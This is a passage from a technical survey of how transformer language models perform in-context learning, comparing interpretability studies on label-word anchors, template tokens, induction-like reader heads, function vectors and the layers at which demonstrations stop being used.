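Steps 2 and 3 form an induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. One attention head always copies information from the previous token, so the vector at "Obama" already contains "Barack". At the second "Barack", another head, called an induction head, matches "Barack" to this copied information, attends to "Obama" and raises its score. The reviews in a sentiment prompt don't repeat word for word, so the match would have to depend on their meaning.

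The study looked for each step in Llama 3 and Falcon models, using six classification datasets. For step 1, the researchers found each text's 64 nearest neighbours among 512 texts, once using the language model's vectors and once using vectors from a separate model built to represent whole sentences. The two sets of neighbours overlapped most when the language model's vectors came from the token before the label. In Llama 3 70B, this overlap grew over roughly the first 28 of 80 layers.

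For step 2, they counted the attention heads in which a label word attends strongly to the token before it. The count barely changed when they replaced the labels with wrong ones, and the same copying happened at tokens that weren't labels. The model seems to copy from each token to the next everywhere, which helps in-context learning.

For step 3, they classified a head as an induction head if the last position gave the label words more than five times the attention they would get if attention were spread equally over all tokens. More than half of these heads didn't favour the correct labels. This definition is looser than the original, since a head can attend strongly to label words without comparing any reviews.

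### What it costs to block each step

To test whether the model needs these connections, the researchers blocked them in Llama 3 8B, starting with the first layer and extending the block to higher layers. With four demonstrations and nothing blocked, accuracy was 68.55%. The table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points. The control blocks the same number of randomly chosen connections.

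| Blocked edges | First quarter of layers | First half | All layers | Control, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −5.0 | −15.8 | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| New text to the last position | −13.9 | −21.1 | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Token before the label to the label | −2.2 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the last position | −5.1 | −10.0 | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Without any demonstrations, accuracy was 50.65%, so the demonstrations added 17.9 points. Blocking the direct edges from the labels to the last position removed 10.2 of these points, or about 57%. The prediction therefore depends partly on these direct edges, but about 43% of the benefit remains without them.

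The first row doesn't fit this calculation, because its loss is larger than the whole benefit of the demonstrations. Blocking the demonstration texts leaves an accuracy of about 38%, well below the result without demonstrations and close to the 32.5% expected from guessing. The block must therefore mislead the model as well as deprive it of information. The researchers suggest that without their texts, all the colons look alike. The last position would then match every colon in the prompt equally well and copy the labels that follow them, whatever the new text is about.

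In prompts where none of the four demonstrations had the correct label, accuracy was 33.4%. Blocking the demonstration texts reduced it to about 2%, but blocking the edges from the labels to the last position raised it to 56.4%, slightly above the result without demonstrations. Falcon 7B improved from 27.4% to 56.7% under the same block. If the correct label isn't in the prompt, copying a label from it can only produce a wrong answer. An ordinary disturbance would be unlikely to improve accuracy this much, so the result is strong evidence that these edges push the model towards the labels they come from.

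The small loss in the third row is a problem for step 2. If the label words received information about their reviews only through the preceding colon, blocking that edge should prevent the matching in step 3 and cause about as large a loss as blocking the labels themselves. The loss was only a third as large. The label words may get information directly from their reviews, or attending to the possible labels may help the prediction at the last position even without information about which review each label belongs to.

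### Ways around the label words

The researchers propose three bypasses to explain why the model does better than expected when they block parts of the circuit:

- **Parallel circuits.** Different heads may carry out the three steps several times, at different depths. This could explain why no single group of layers accounts for everything. But it can't explain what remains after blocking the labels in all layers, because every copy of the circuit needs those edges.
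- **Direct decoding.** The last position has already gathered information from the new review, and the output layer can turn some of that into a label without consulting the demonstrations. This is how a model can classify a text with no demonstrations at all. Demonstrations could still help, because the study found that they improve the vector for the new text.
- **Shortcut induction.** The model also makes a prediction at the colon in each demonstration, based on the demonstrations before it. The final colon could copy from these earlier colons instead of from the label words. Blocking all edges between the colons lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, so this route seems to play a small part.

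Information from the labels "Positive" and "Negative" could also reach the final colon through the words of the new review, which can attend to the labels because they come after the demonstrations. The experiment blocked only the direct edges from the labels to the final colon. The 57% therefore measures only the direct route, and the label words may contribute more in total.

### What the new example may read

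*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* blocks this indirect route by restricting what every token of the new example can attend to. The researchers divided the demonstrations into content words, stopwords (here mostly punctuation and function words) and template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:". The model processed the whole prompt as usual, except that the new example's tokens could attend to only some of these groups. They could always attend to an instruction that listed the possible answers.

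The table gives the average accuracy over six datasets with four demonstrations:

| Visible to the new example | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 36.0% | 59.5% | 54.6% |
| Labels and content words | 37.9% | 49.5% | 47.9% |
| Labels and stopwords | 59.4% | 77.9% | 72.3% |
| Labels and template tokens | 67.3% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Everything | 70.7% | 80.2% | 81.6% |

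In Llama 2 7B, access to the demonstrations' content words raised accuracy by 1.9 points over the level without demonstrations, compared with 23.4 points for stopwords and 31.3 for template tokens. With access to only the labels and the template, all three models came within about three points of their normal accuracy, so direct attention from the new example to the other words in the demonstrations adds little.

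The experiment shows that label words are of little use to these models if the models can read only content words alongside them. It doesn't show that template tokens matter more than label words, because the label words were visible in every condition with demonstrations. On news topics, Llama 2 7B's accuracy with only content words and label words visible was 0.9%, while guessing among the four topics would give 25%. The model was probably not answering with a topic at all, as in the anchor experiment that kept only the stored vectors of the label words.

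Part of the gain from the template is therefore probably due to format. Without demonstrations, Llama 2 7B got 0% on one of the six datasets and 6.4% on another, so anything that got it to answer in the right format would raise the average substantially. On the other four datasets, template tokens added about 18 points instead of 31.

The results for stopwords are harder to interpret. Llama 2 7B scored 59.4% with labels and stopwords, but only 37.9% when the content words were added, the same as with content words and no stopwords. It would be odd for adding content words to cancel the whole benefit of stopwords. The line break counts as both a stopword and a template token, and the researchers hid it in some conditions because of this overlap. The apparent benefit of stopwords may come largely from the line break.

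The pattern also varies between models, and evidently not all of them need the template tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, hiding the template while leaving the stopwords and content visible still gave 81.4% on three datasets, compared with 85.6% for labels and template tokens.

### Does the template contain the examples?

If template tokens were only formatting, it shouldn't matter whether they could attend to the reviews. The researchers compared hiding the content words from the new example with deleting them from the prompt. The label, stopword and template vectors can contain information from the content words only if those words are hidden rather than deleted.

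Hiding the content words did less harm than leaving them out in all four models. Llama 7B reached 72.8% when they were hidden and 54.9% when they were missing, and the differences in the other models ranged from 5.5 to 12.8 points. Some tokens in the demonstrations must therefore store information from the content. Like the similar anchor experiment, this doesn't establish how much of that information is in the label words and how much is in the template.

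Another group of experiments changed the template itself. The researchers replaced "Article" and "Answer" with meaningless strings such as "dsafjkldafdsajk", either using the same strings in every example or different ones each time:

| Template | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 81.6% |
| Meaningless, same in every example | 52.6% | 15.5% | 49.3% | 68.2% |
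| Meaningless, different each time | 38.8% | 11.6% | 24.3% | 64.2% |

Using meaningful template words and repeating them both help. But Llama 33B still did fairly well with a different meaningless string each time. It apparently needs to detect where an input ends and an answer begins, and can do so without familiar words. Llama 7B, however, often seems to have stopped answering with a label.

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* reports a similar result on film reviews. Normal accuracy was 91.6%. Deleting the line breaks did no harm (93.4%), but deleting the colons reduced accuracy to 85.7%, and deleting the words "sentence:" and "sentiment:" reduced it to 79.1%. Deleting all of these reduced it to 51.0%, about chance. Replacing each colon with "@" barely changed accuracy (91.4%), but replacing it with "hello" reduced accuracy to 78.9%, and replacing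 it with "positive" reduced it to 71.5%. Another symbol can evidently replace the colon, but both words did more harm than deleting it, especially "positive", which is also a possible answer.

### Which routes are enough?

Blocking an edge shows whether the model needs it, but not which edges would be enough on their own. Bakalova and colleagues tested whether a small set of edges was enough in Gemma-2 2B by disabling all the others.

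They used short word pairs, such as a country and its capital, with a tab between the two words and a line break after each pair. They disabled an edge by replacing the keys and values it delivers with ones from a prompt of random words, rather than by removing the edge. For example, the last position might read a vector from a random word in place of the one from "Paris". The random prompt had the same tabs and line breaks, so a disabled edge could still convey that the text was a list of pairs, but not what the pairs had in common.

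The first set they tested was the simplest version of the anchor account. Each answer could read its own input, and the last position could read the answers and the new input. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Full model | Simple route | With edges between demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | None added |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
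| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalization | 99% | 55% | 97% |

The simple route preserved at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on the first three tasks, with either three or ten demonstrations, but less than 60% on the other two. The anchor account is therefore nearly sufficient for some tasks but clearly insufficient for others. With 100 test prompts per task, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the losses on capitals and capitalization are far too large for that.

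The missing information came from edges between the demonstrations. For capitals, letting each country attend to the previous country and each capital attend to the previous capital was enough. For capitalization, each answer had to attend to all earlier answers. With these edges and ten demonstrations, the model recovered at least 90% of its full accuracy on every task.

These edges mostly carry information about what kind of words are likely to appear. Replacing the earlier countries with other countries did not make the predictions worse, but replacing them with unrelated words did. Without this information, the model often copied the new word unchanged.

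Bakalova and colleagues call the whole process contextualize-then-aggregate. In the lower half of the network, each demonstration takes in information from earlier ones. The last position then combines the results in the middle and upper layers. The anchor account has two similar stages, but in it, the label words gather information mainly from their own demonstrations.

The importance of the first stage changed with model size, but differently across tasks. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the simple route gave 80% on capitals, close to the full model's 89%, so the edges between countries added little. On capitalization, the simple route gave only 34%, compared with 100% for the full model.

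### When the demonstrations are ambiguous

The edges between demonstrations matter more when many of the demonstrations are ambiguous. In a harder version of the past-tense task, seven of the ten pairs used verbs like "put", whose past tense is also "put", so these pairs could equally be examples of copying. The full model still got 95% right, but the simple route got only 56%, down from 93% on the normal task. Adding a larger set of edges between the demonstrations, including ones that pass through the tabs, restored accuracy to about 90%.

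Information that the task is about past tenses might pass from the clear pairs to the ambiguous ones. Alternatively, the clear pairs might change in response to the ambiguous ones in a way that gives the clear pairs more influence on the answer. Bakalova and colleagues distinguished these explanations by replacing what the last position receives from each kind of pair.

Replacing the vectors at the ambiguous answers with ones from a prompt of only ambiguous pairs had no effect, so the model didn't depend on any information from the clear pairs in those vectors. Replacing the vectors at the clear answers with ones from a prompt of only clear pairs lowered accuracy from 90% to 46%, even though the new vectors still contained the right task. The vectors at the clear answers must therefore change when the prompt also includes ambiguous pairs, and the model needs that change to choose the right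 task.

### Why the studies disagree about template tokens

Bakalova and colleagues also disabled every edge to or from the tabs and line breaks inside the demonstrations, leaving the rest of the model intact. With ten demonstrations, accuracy changed by no more than eight points on any task, and by no more than three in the nine-billion-parameter version. These separators seem almost irrelevant, but hiding the template from Llama 2 7B removed nearly all the benefit of the demonstrations.

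An important difference between the two studies is the intervention each used. Hiding a template token removes everything it provides, including the sign that the prompt has a template. Replacing its keys and values with those from a random prompt removes information about the particular words but preserves that sign. The first intervention did great damage and the second almost none, as we would expect if the main function of template tokens is to show the model where an answer belongs.

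This explanation also applies to the token before the label. Blocking the demonstration texts from that token lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 30.6 points. The drop may not mean that the text has to pass through that token, because zeroing an edge can also disrupt the model's recognition of the format, as Bakalova and colleagues point out. In their experiments, a direct edge from each input to its answer was largely enough. That would also explain why blocking the edge from the colon to the label had so little effect in Llama 3.

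However, the tasks and templates differed too. The two studies that found template tokens important mainly used sentences or paragraphs as input, with words such as "sentiment:" or "Answer:" before the label. Bakalova and colleagues used inputs of one or a few words, separated from the label by a tab. Information about a single country can easily pass directly to the label token, but a summary at the colon could be more useful for a long news article. A word such as "sentiment" may also help determine what the model extracts from the text, which a tab can't do.

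The separators sometimes mattered even in Gemma, where disabling them reduced accuracy from 95% to 85% on the prompts with seven ambiguous pairs. The safest conclusion is that template tokens always help to mark the format and sometimes also carry information about the examples. To measure the second role separately, researchers would need to apply the replacement method to long texts with an ordinary template.

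### Function vectors

The last position can combine the demonstrations into a fairly general description of the task. Two 2023 studies, by Todd and colleagues and by Hendel and colleagues, found vectors that make a model perform a task without any demonstrations. Todd and colleagues call these function vectors. If a researcher extracts one from a prompt about capitals and adds it to the residual stream after the single word "Japan", the model may answer "Tokyo".

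A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a small group of attention heads at the last position. To find these heads, researchers copy each head's output from a normal prompt into one with shuffled answers and see which heads do most to restore the right answer. Bakalova and colleagues selected the top ten for each task in Gemma-2 2B. Most of these heads were part of the circuits the team had already found, and they read mainly from the answers in the demonstrations. They thus belong to the second stage, which takes place mostly in the middle and upper layers.

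Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, investigated how much each demonstration contributes. They let the last position attend to only one demonstration and the new input, extracted the function vector $v_i$, and repeated this for every demonstration. They then tried to reconstruct the normal function vector as a weighted sum:

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

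The weight $w_i$ depends on the demonstration's position in the prompt, but not on its content. In Gemma-2 2B, the reconstructed vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. In most cases, the model also performed the task almost as well with the reconstructed vectors as with the real ones.

Some of this agreement follows from how attention works. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so the contributions from separate demonstrations should add up to roughly the total. It is more informative that one fixed set of weights works for many different prompts. Ordinarily, the model seems to give more weight to recent demonstrations but not to more useful ones.

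When some demonstrations are ambiguous, the function vector heads attend more to the clear ones, even if attention between demonstrations is blocked. Allowing that attention strengthens the preference. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* concludes that attention between demonstrations improves the function vector most consistently by changing where these heads attend, and that its effect on what the heads copy varies more between tasks.

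Function vectors offer an alternative to step 3 of the three-step circuit. An induction head should attend most to demonstrations that resemble the new input, but Bakalova and colleagues found no sign of this in their tasks. Accuracy showed almost no change when they swapped in queries or keys from other prompts for the same task. Both mechanisms may still exist, because resemblance is more useful in some tasks than in others. A film review is likely to have the same label as similar reviews, but knowing which earlier country is most like Japan doesn't help to find Japan's capital.

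### One demonstration is rarely essential

If the demonstrations all contribute to the same description of the task, removing one may have little effect. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested this in Llama-3.2-3B. They replaced the internal vectors of a prompt whose examples repeat a word with averages from prompts whose examples put a word into capitals. They checked whether the model put the new word into capitals instead of repeating it.

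Replacing the vectors at all the answers in layer 8 of 28 switched the task in 94% of cases. Replacing them at all the inputs never switched it, and neither did replacing them in only the last demonstration. Adding strong noise at the final token of the last demonstration didn't reduce accuracy either. A researcher who blocks one demonstration at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

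The 94% comes from one of the best combinations of tasks. Only seven of the 56 combinations reached 50%, and the average was 16.7%. Nothing transferred between two versions of the capitals task that differed only in a full stop after the answer. The vectors at the answers seem to contain a lot about the form of the output, so the experiment doesn't show that they store a general description of the task.

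### At which layer are the examples no longer needed?

These experiments test which tokens the model attends to. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), Sia, Mueller and Duh asked through which layer the model needs to keep attending to them. They had models translate between English and French after five examples, and blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer through the last, a method they call layer-from context masking. If the translation is still good when attention is blocked from layer 16 onward, the model must have taken what it needs from the examples in earlier layers.

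The prompts marked each sentence and its translation with only "Q:" and "A:", so the format didn't give the task away. When the block started in the early layers, the models hardly translated at all. Over a few layers near the middle, performance rose steeply, and after that it stayed close to normal:

| Model | Number of layers | Examples no longer needed from about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | Layer 25 |
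| BLOOM 3B | 30 | Layers 15–20 |
| Llama 7B | 32 | Layer 18 into French, 14 into English |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Layer 16 into French, 13 into English |

The Llama 7B figures come from the first version of the study, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024). Further training to follow instructions did not noticeably change the layer in either Llama model, and the number of examples did not noticeably change it in GPT-Neo or BLOOM. For writing code, the corresponding point was around layer 19 in the three-billion-parameter StarCoder2 and layers 20 to 23 in the larger StarCoder2 model.

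To check whether the models had by then also stopped using the sentence they had to translate, Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the entire prompt, leaving only the words that the model had already generated. Performance recovered much later in this test, and in GPT-Neo and Llama 7B it never reached its normal level. The models evidently stop using the examples well before they stop using that sentence.

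The result has a practical use, because a model doesn't have to process the examples in layers where nothing reads them. With $n$ layers, $k$ examples of similar length to the new input, and no need for the examples after layer $r$, the saving is roughly

$$\frac{n-r}{n} \cdot \frac{k}{k+1}$$

For layer 14 of 32 and five examples, this is about 47% of the computation.

However, the model may stop needing the examples earlier in translation than in most tasks. These models have already learned to translate, so the examples only have to indicate the task and language. Once the model has produced a few French words, its own output also makes the task clear. If the examples assigned arbitrary labels to reviews, the model might need them for longer.

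Still, the classification results for Llama 3 8B suggest a similar depth. Blocking attention from the last position to the labels in the first half of the layers lowered performance by 10.0 points, and doing so in all layers lowered it by only another 0.2. In Llama 3 70B, the heads that attend to the correct labels were most common at layer 31 of 80. The vectors that switched the task in Llama-3.2-3B worked at layer 8 of 28 and had almost no effect by layer 16.

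The reading stage in these models is therefore closer to the middle of the network than to its end. The anchor account, which is based mainly on GPT-2 and GPT-J, places this stage in deep layers. The older GPT-Neo fits that account, since it depends on the examples until about layer 25 of 32. The difference may be due to the model family, or to the original evidence for the reading stage, which came from saliency scores and correlations with attention rather than from blocking these edges.

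## What does a label token store, and how is it read?

Blocking experiments show that the prediction depends on label tokens, but not what those tokens store. Gao and Gao investigated this with activation patching in three small open models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). They conclude that each label token stores both the label itself and the class of the sentence before it.

They mostly used arbitrary labels, as in this made-up prompt:

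> A warm and funny film -> foo
> Two hours of tedium -> bar
> A delight from start to finish -> foo
> I wanted my money back -> bar
> I would happily see it again ->

Nothing in the model's training links "foo" to good reviews, so the model has to get the link from the prompt. Gao and Gao measure success by the margin, which is the natural log of the right label's probability minus the natural log of the other label's probability, in nats. A margin of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and 2 nats means about 7.4 times.

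### A label and a class

To locate the label, Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which lowered Qwen's margin for the original answer by 7.18 nats. When they instead copied only the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21–29 (of 36) from the swapped prompt into the original one, they got 86% of that drop.

Copying both keys and values in every layer reproduces the whole drop, but only the partial copies are informative. The full copy would reproduce the drop in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens and the copy replaces everything that other tokens can receive from them.

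To locate the class, they kept the labels and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that a "foo" might follow a complaint. The margin fell by 2.87 nats, which divides the odds of the right answer by about 18. Gao and Gao attribute 2.35 of the 2.87 nats to the keys at the label tokens in layers 21–29. However, their full list of results describes this patch as keys and values together. A test on the eight heads that read the labels most selectively separates the two better:

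| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Keys of eight heads | Values of eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence from the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

As a control, replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by 0.08 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The label token may store more about its sentence than the class, but the answer depends mainly on the class.

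This division suits how attention works, because keys help determine where a head attends and values determine what it copies. If the key at "foo" encodes a good review, a head at the final arrow can attend to that position when the new review is also good, and copy "foo" from it.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, had proposed the same division for Llama-7B and GPT-J. They found that the values at label tokens contained the label, and that attention shifted between the labels when the prediction changed. But they didn't swap keys and values separately, so Gao and Gao's evidence is more direct.

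### One prompt, step by step

In Qwen, whose layers Gao and Gao number from 0 to 35, the made-up prompt would go through four main steps:

1. **Writing the class.** In layers 10–23, about twenty heads attend from each label token to the sentence in front of it and add that sentence's class to the label token's vector. The first "foo" now also encodes a good review.
2. **Encoding the new review.** At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 add information about the class of "I would happily see it again".
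3. **Matching.** About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare this information with the keys at the label tokens. They attend more to the two "foo" tokens than to the two "bar" tokens.
4. **Copying.** The readers bring "foo" to the final arrow, where later heads and MLP sublayers help to turn it into a higher score for that word.

The readers are similar to induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of a repeated token.

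The first step involves many heads with small effects. No writer head accounts for more than 5% of the effect of changing a sentence, while the top twenty together account for 64–92%. The second step is concentrated in fewer heads. When Gao and Gao replaced the new review with one of the other class, the margin fell by 1.33 nats. Copying only the two heads' outputs from that prompt into the original one lowered the margin by 0.53 nats, or 40% of the full drop. Copying the outputs of random pairs of heads from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.05 nats. In the other two models, more heads share this step.

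The class information at the final arrow is nearly orthogonal to the class information at the label tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. The readers' query and key matrices therefore have to convert both into a form in which they match.

On some tasks, the models fail at the first step. For example, they couldn't learn to label words by whether the number of letters was even, no matter how many demonstrations they were given. When Gao and Gao added an artificial class signal to the relevant label tokens and the final arrow, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Evidently, the later steps can use a class that the model doesn't compute itself.

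### How repeated labels draw attention off the sink

Most text doesn't contain labelled examples, so a model that copied an earlier label after every arrow would often be wrong. In these models, the readers copy much more when at least one label has already appeared twice. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

When no label repeats, the readers put most of their attention on the first token, the attention sink. One reader in layer 29 put 91% of its attention there when four demonstrations had four different labels, but 21% when two labels appeared twice each.

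A simplified version of Gao and Gao's formula shows how a signal can make this difference. Suppose a prompt has $N$ label tokens, of which $n$ match the new review. Let $L$ be a reader's attention score for each matching label and $S$ its score for the sink, both measured relative to the non-matching labels. If we ignore all other tokens, the share of attention on matching labels is

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + e^{S}}$$

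When two of the four labels match, $L = 1.5$ and $S = 4$, the matching labels get about 14% of the attention and the sink gets 83%. If $S$ falls to 1, the matching labels get 66% and the sink gets 20%. The reader can therefore start to copy the label even if its ability to distinguish the classes doesn't change.

The repeat signal works in much the same way. In layers 1–9, sixteen heads attend from a label token to earlier copies of the same token. Heads in layers 20–23 then bring this information to the final arrow, where it forms a single direction in the residual stream. Gao and Gao added this direction to the residual stream on prompts without repeated labels, which lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three readers. Random directions of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

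The source of the signal is only partly clear. The vector at the final arrow had a value of about +18 along this direction with repeated labels and about −21 without them. Ablating the sixteen heads lowered the value from +18 to about zero, less than half of the way to −21. In a second test on fresh prompts, the ablation lowered it only to +13 and reduced the margin by 0.28 nats. Ablating the corresponding heads in SmolLM3 and Llama also shifted the signal in the expected direction, but the effect on the answer didn't match the pattern seen in Qwen. Llama also depends less on repetition, since it still answered with a label on 67% of the prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

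Gao and Gao suggest that models learn this signal because repeated labels indicate that the text follows a consistent pattern. To test this, they trained tiny transformers from scratch on an artificial labelling task. When copying the matching label was always correct, no repeat signal developed. When they made the answer unpredictable on prompts without repeated labels, the signal appeared in all four models that learned the task. These models gave the right label an advantage of about 9 nats on prompts with repeats and only about 2 nats on the others. This supports the explanation, but experiments on models with 3.4 million parameters and an artificial vocabulary can't establish what happened when Qwen was trained.

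The formula has mixed support. When fitted separately to each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations, it predicted the attention on matching labels to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is a generous standard, because many of these heads put only a few hundredths of their attention on matching labels. The formula also worked fairly well with one demonstration per class, but it failed with eighteen demonstrations, where it predicted too much attention on matching labels for over 90% of the heads. One reader put a total of 18% of its attention on matching labels when there were six of them, and 19% when there were nine. Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are.

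### Heads that oppose the latest label

The readers tend to favour recent demonstrations. In the made-up prompt, this would favour "bar", the label just before the new review, although "foo" is correct. Gao and Gao found 24 heads in layers 22–34 of Qwen, which they call "brakes", that lower the score of the most recent label.

Ablating all 24 brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. So the brakes make the model less confident in the right answer on average, but without them it was biased toward whichever label came last. They seem to make the answer depend less on the order of the demonstrations, though reordering the demonstrations still changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

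Yu and Ananiadou trace the preference for recent labels to how positional information enters the attention scores. Removing that information from the heads they had identified reduced the variation in accuracy across demonstration orders by 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J. Much of the order effect must therefore arise elsewhere.

It is unknown how models acquire brakes. Gao and Gao expected further training on long lists of demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, because a preference for the latest label does more harm in long lists. But after 400 training steps, the brakes were no stronger than after the same amount of training on short lists.

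### Why removing one head shows little

A researcher who ablated one head at a time could easily miss most of this mechanism. In Qwen, ablating any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats, and ablating any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Gao and Gao chose the twenty readers on one set of prompts and tested them on another, so the result isn't just an artefact of the selection.

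One reason is that no head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires direct contributions from at least seven heads if heads alone produce it. When the new review changes class, 14 heads account for half of the direct change in attention output, and 46 account for 80%.

Limited strength is only part of the explanation, because a few stronger readers can't replace the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. But ablating the other seventeen lowered it by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the three reduced this loss only to 0.46. Amplifying them further made the result worse. The other readers must contribute something that these three lack, and Gao and Gao don't know why training spread the work across so many readers.

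Yu and Ananiadou seem to have found a much more concentrated mechanism. They identified six heads that favour "foo" and six that favour "bar" in each of their models. Zeroing the heads that favour the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. But in Llama-7B, zeroing the "foo" heads also raised accuracy from 89.0% to 99.2% on prompts where "bar" was correct, because the model now answered "bar" almost every time. A few heads can therefore control the balance between two labels, but this doesn't show that they are mainly responsible for finding the correct one.

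### What passes through the readers

Suitable attention patterns don't prove that one head passes information to another, so Gao and Gao tested the connections. They replaced the sentence in one demonstration with one from the other class and ran Qwen on the changed prompt. Then they copied only the outputs of twenty readers at the final arrow into a run on the original prompt. With rare words as labels, this lowered the margin by 1.08 nats, 60% of the 1.80-nat drop from changing the sentence itself.

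They repeated the test while keeping the inputs to later components at their original values, so that those components couldn't respond to the change:

| What can respond to the readers | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Everything | −1.08 |
| Everything except attention in layers 30–35 | −0.81 |
| Everything except attention and MLP sublayers in layers 30–35 | −0.39 |

About a quarter of the readers' effect depends on late attention heads and about 40% on late MLP sublayers. The remaining third reaches the output without the late layers. The 40% of the original effect that bypasses these twenty readers may well pass through some of the roughly seventy others.

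The route differs between models. In SmolLM3, copying the outputs of twenty readers reproduced the whole effect of the changed sentence. In Llama, it reproduced about half the effect, and blocking the late layers' response did not reduce that half.

Gao and Gao ran a similar test on the repeat signal. When they added the signal at the final arrow but removed it from the queries of the twenty readers, its effect on the answer fell by only a quarter to a third. The signal therefore acts partly through the readers' attention, but most of its effect reaches the answer by routes that Gao and Gao couldn't identify.

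They also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough by replacing the outputs of all other heads at the final arrow with outputs from a different prompt. With 79 heads left intact, Qwen's margin for rare-word labels fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats, compared with 0.16 for a random set of about the same size. With a larger set of 189 heads, the margin rose to 2.40, more than twice the normal value, because many of the heads left out normally reduce it. The larger set is therefore sufficient to produce the right label, but it doesn't reproduce the model's normal behaviour. Since the replacement affected only the final arrow, the test also doesn't show which heads are sufficient to write the class into the label tokens.

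### Early layers or middle layers?

Wang and colleagues concluded that label words gather information in GPT-2's shallow layers (the first five, or about 10% of the network). In Qwen, the heads that write the class are between about 30% and 65% of the way through the network.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues always blocked attention over a range of layers starting from the first or last layer, so they never isolated the label words in the middle layers alone. Their results show that early layers matter more than late ones, but the middle layers could matter as much as the early ones.

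Isolation also removes the format along with the sentence, whereas Gao and Gao changed only the sentence's class. Without the format, later heads might fail to find the sentence that a label word belongs to, even if they would normally write the class much later. Early isolation could also weaken the repeat signal, because some of the heads that detect repeated labels are in the first few layers. A weaker repeat signal can't explain the main results for GPT-2, where each label appeared only once, but it might contribute to the results for prompts with several demonstrations per class.

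The models and prompts differ too. Wang and colleagues mostly used meaningful labels after words such as "Sentiment:", while Gao and Gao mostly used arbitrary labels after an arrow. Qwen's margin was 5.40 nats when labels such as "animal" and "food" had their normal meanings, and 0.35 nats when Gao and Gao swapped them. The part of the margin that follows the demonstrations is half the sum of these figures, 2.9 nats, and the part that follows the words' meanings is half the difference, 2.5 nats. The part that follows the words' meanings mostly bypasses the mechanism described above.

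However, Wang and colleagues found the same early effect in LLaMA-33B with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", so meaningful labels and old, small models can't be the only reasons.

Evidence from other models doesn't clearly favour one side. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao replaced the keys and values at the label tokens in one group of layers at a time. The class had an effect in layers 7–13 and 14–20, but almost none in layers 0–6 or 21–27. This shows in which layers other tokens use the class, so the label tokens must have received some of it by layer 13, and possibly much earlier. In Gemma-2 2B, Bakalova and colleagues place the exchange of information between demonstrations in the lower half of the network, which includes both early and middle layers.

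A better test would use the same prompts for GPT-2 and Qwen and block only the edges from each label to its own sentence, in a window that moves through every layer. It would also replace the blocked information with information from a sentence of the other class, which would leave the format intact. If the class mattered mainly in the middle layers of both models, the early effect in GPT-2 would probably come from the loss of format or other context. If it mattered early in GPT-2 and later in Qwen, the models would really differ.

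### When one demonstration contains the whole rule

In the review prompt, a single label token holds only part of the task. The first "foo" links good reviews to "foo", but a model also needs a "bar" token to learn the label for bad ones. By contrast, a single pair such as "China->Beijing" can be enough to identify the whole task.

Zheng and colleagues compared these two kinds of task in LLaMA-7B, in a study later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. One demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from 0% to 70%. The other task was to answer "0" for strings of up to five characters and "1" for longer ones. Each demonstration gives some information about where the boundary lies, and the model needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80% accuracy.

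For each task, they copied the vector at the last position, a task vector similar to a function vector, into a prompt without useful demonstrations. For capitals, a task vector from a prompt with at least three demonstrations worked about as well as real demonstrations. For string length, copying the task vector gave only 57% accuracy, while copying the vectors at all the answers gave 66%. In this task, each answer seems to hold a local task vector, and the model has to combine several of them.

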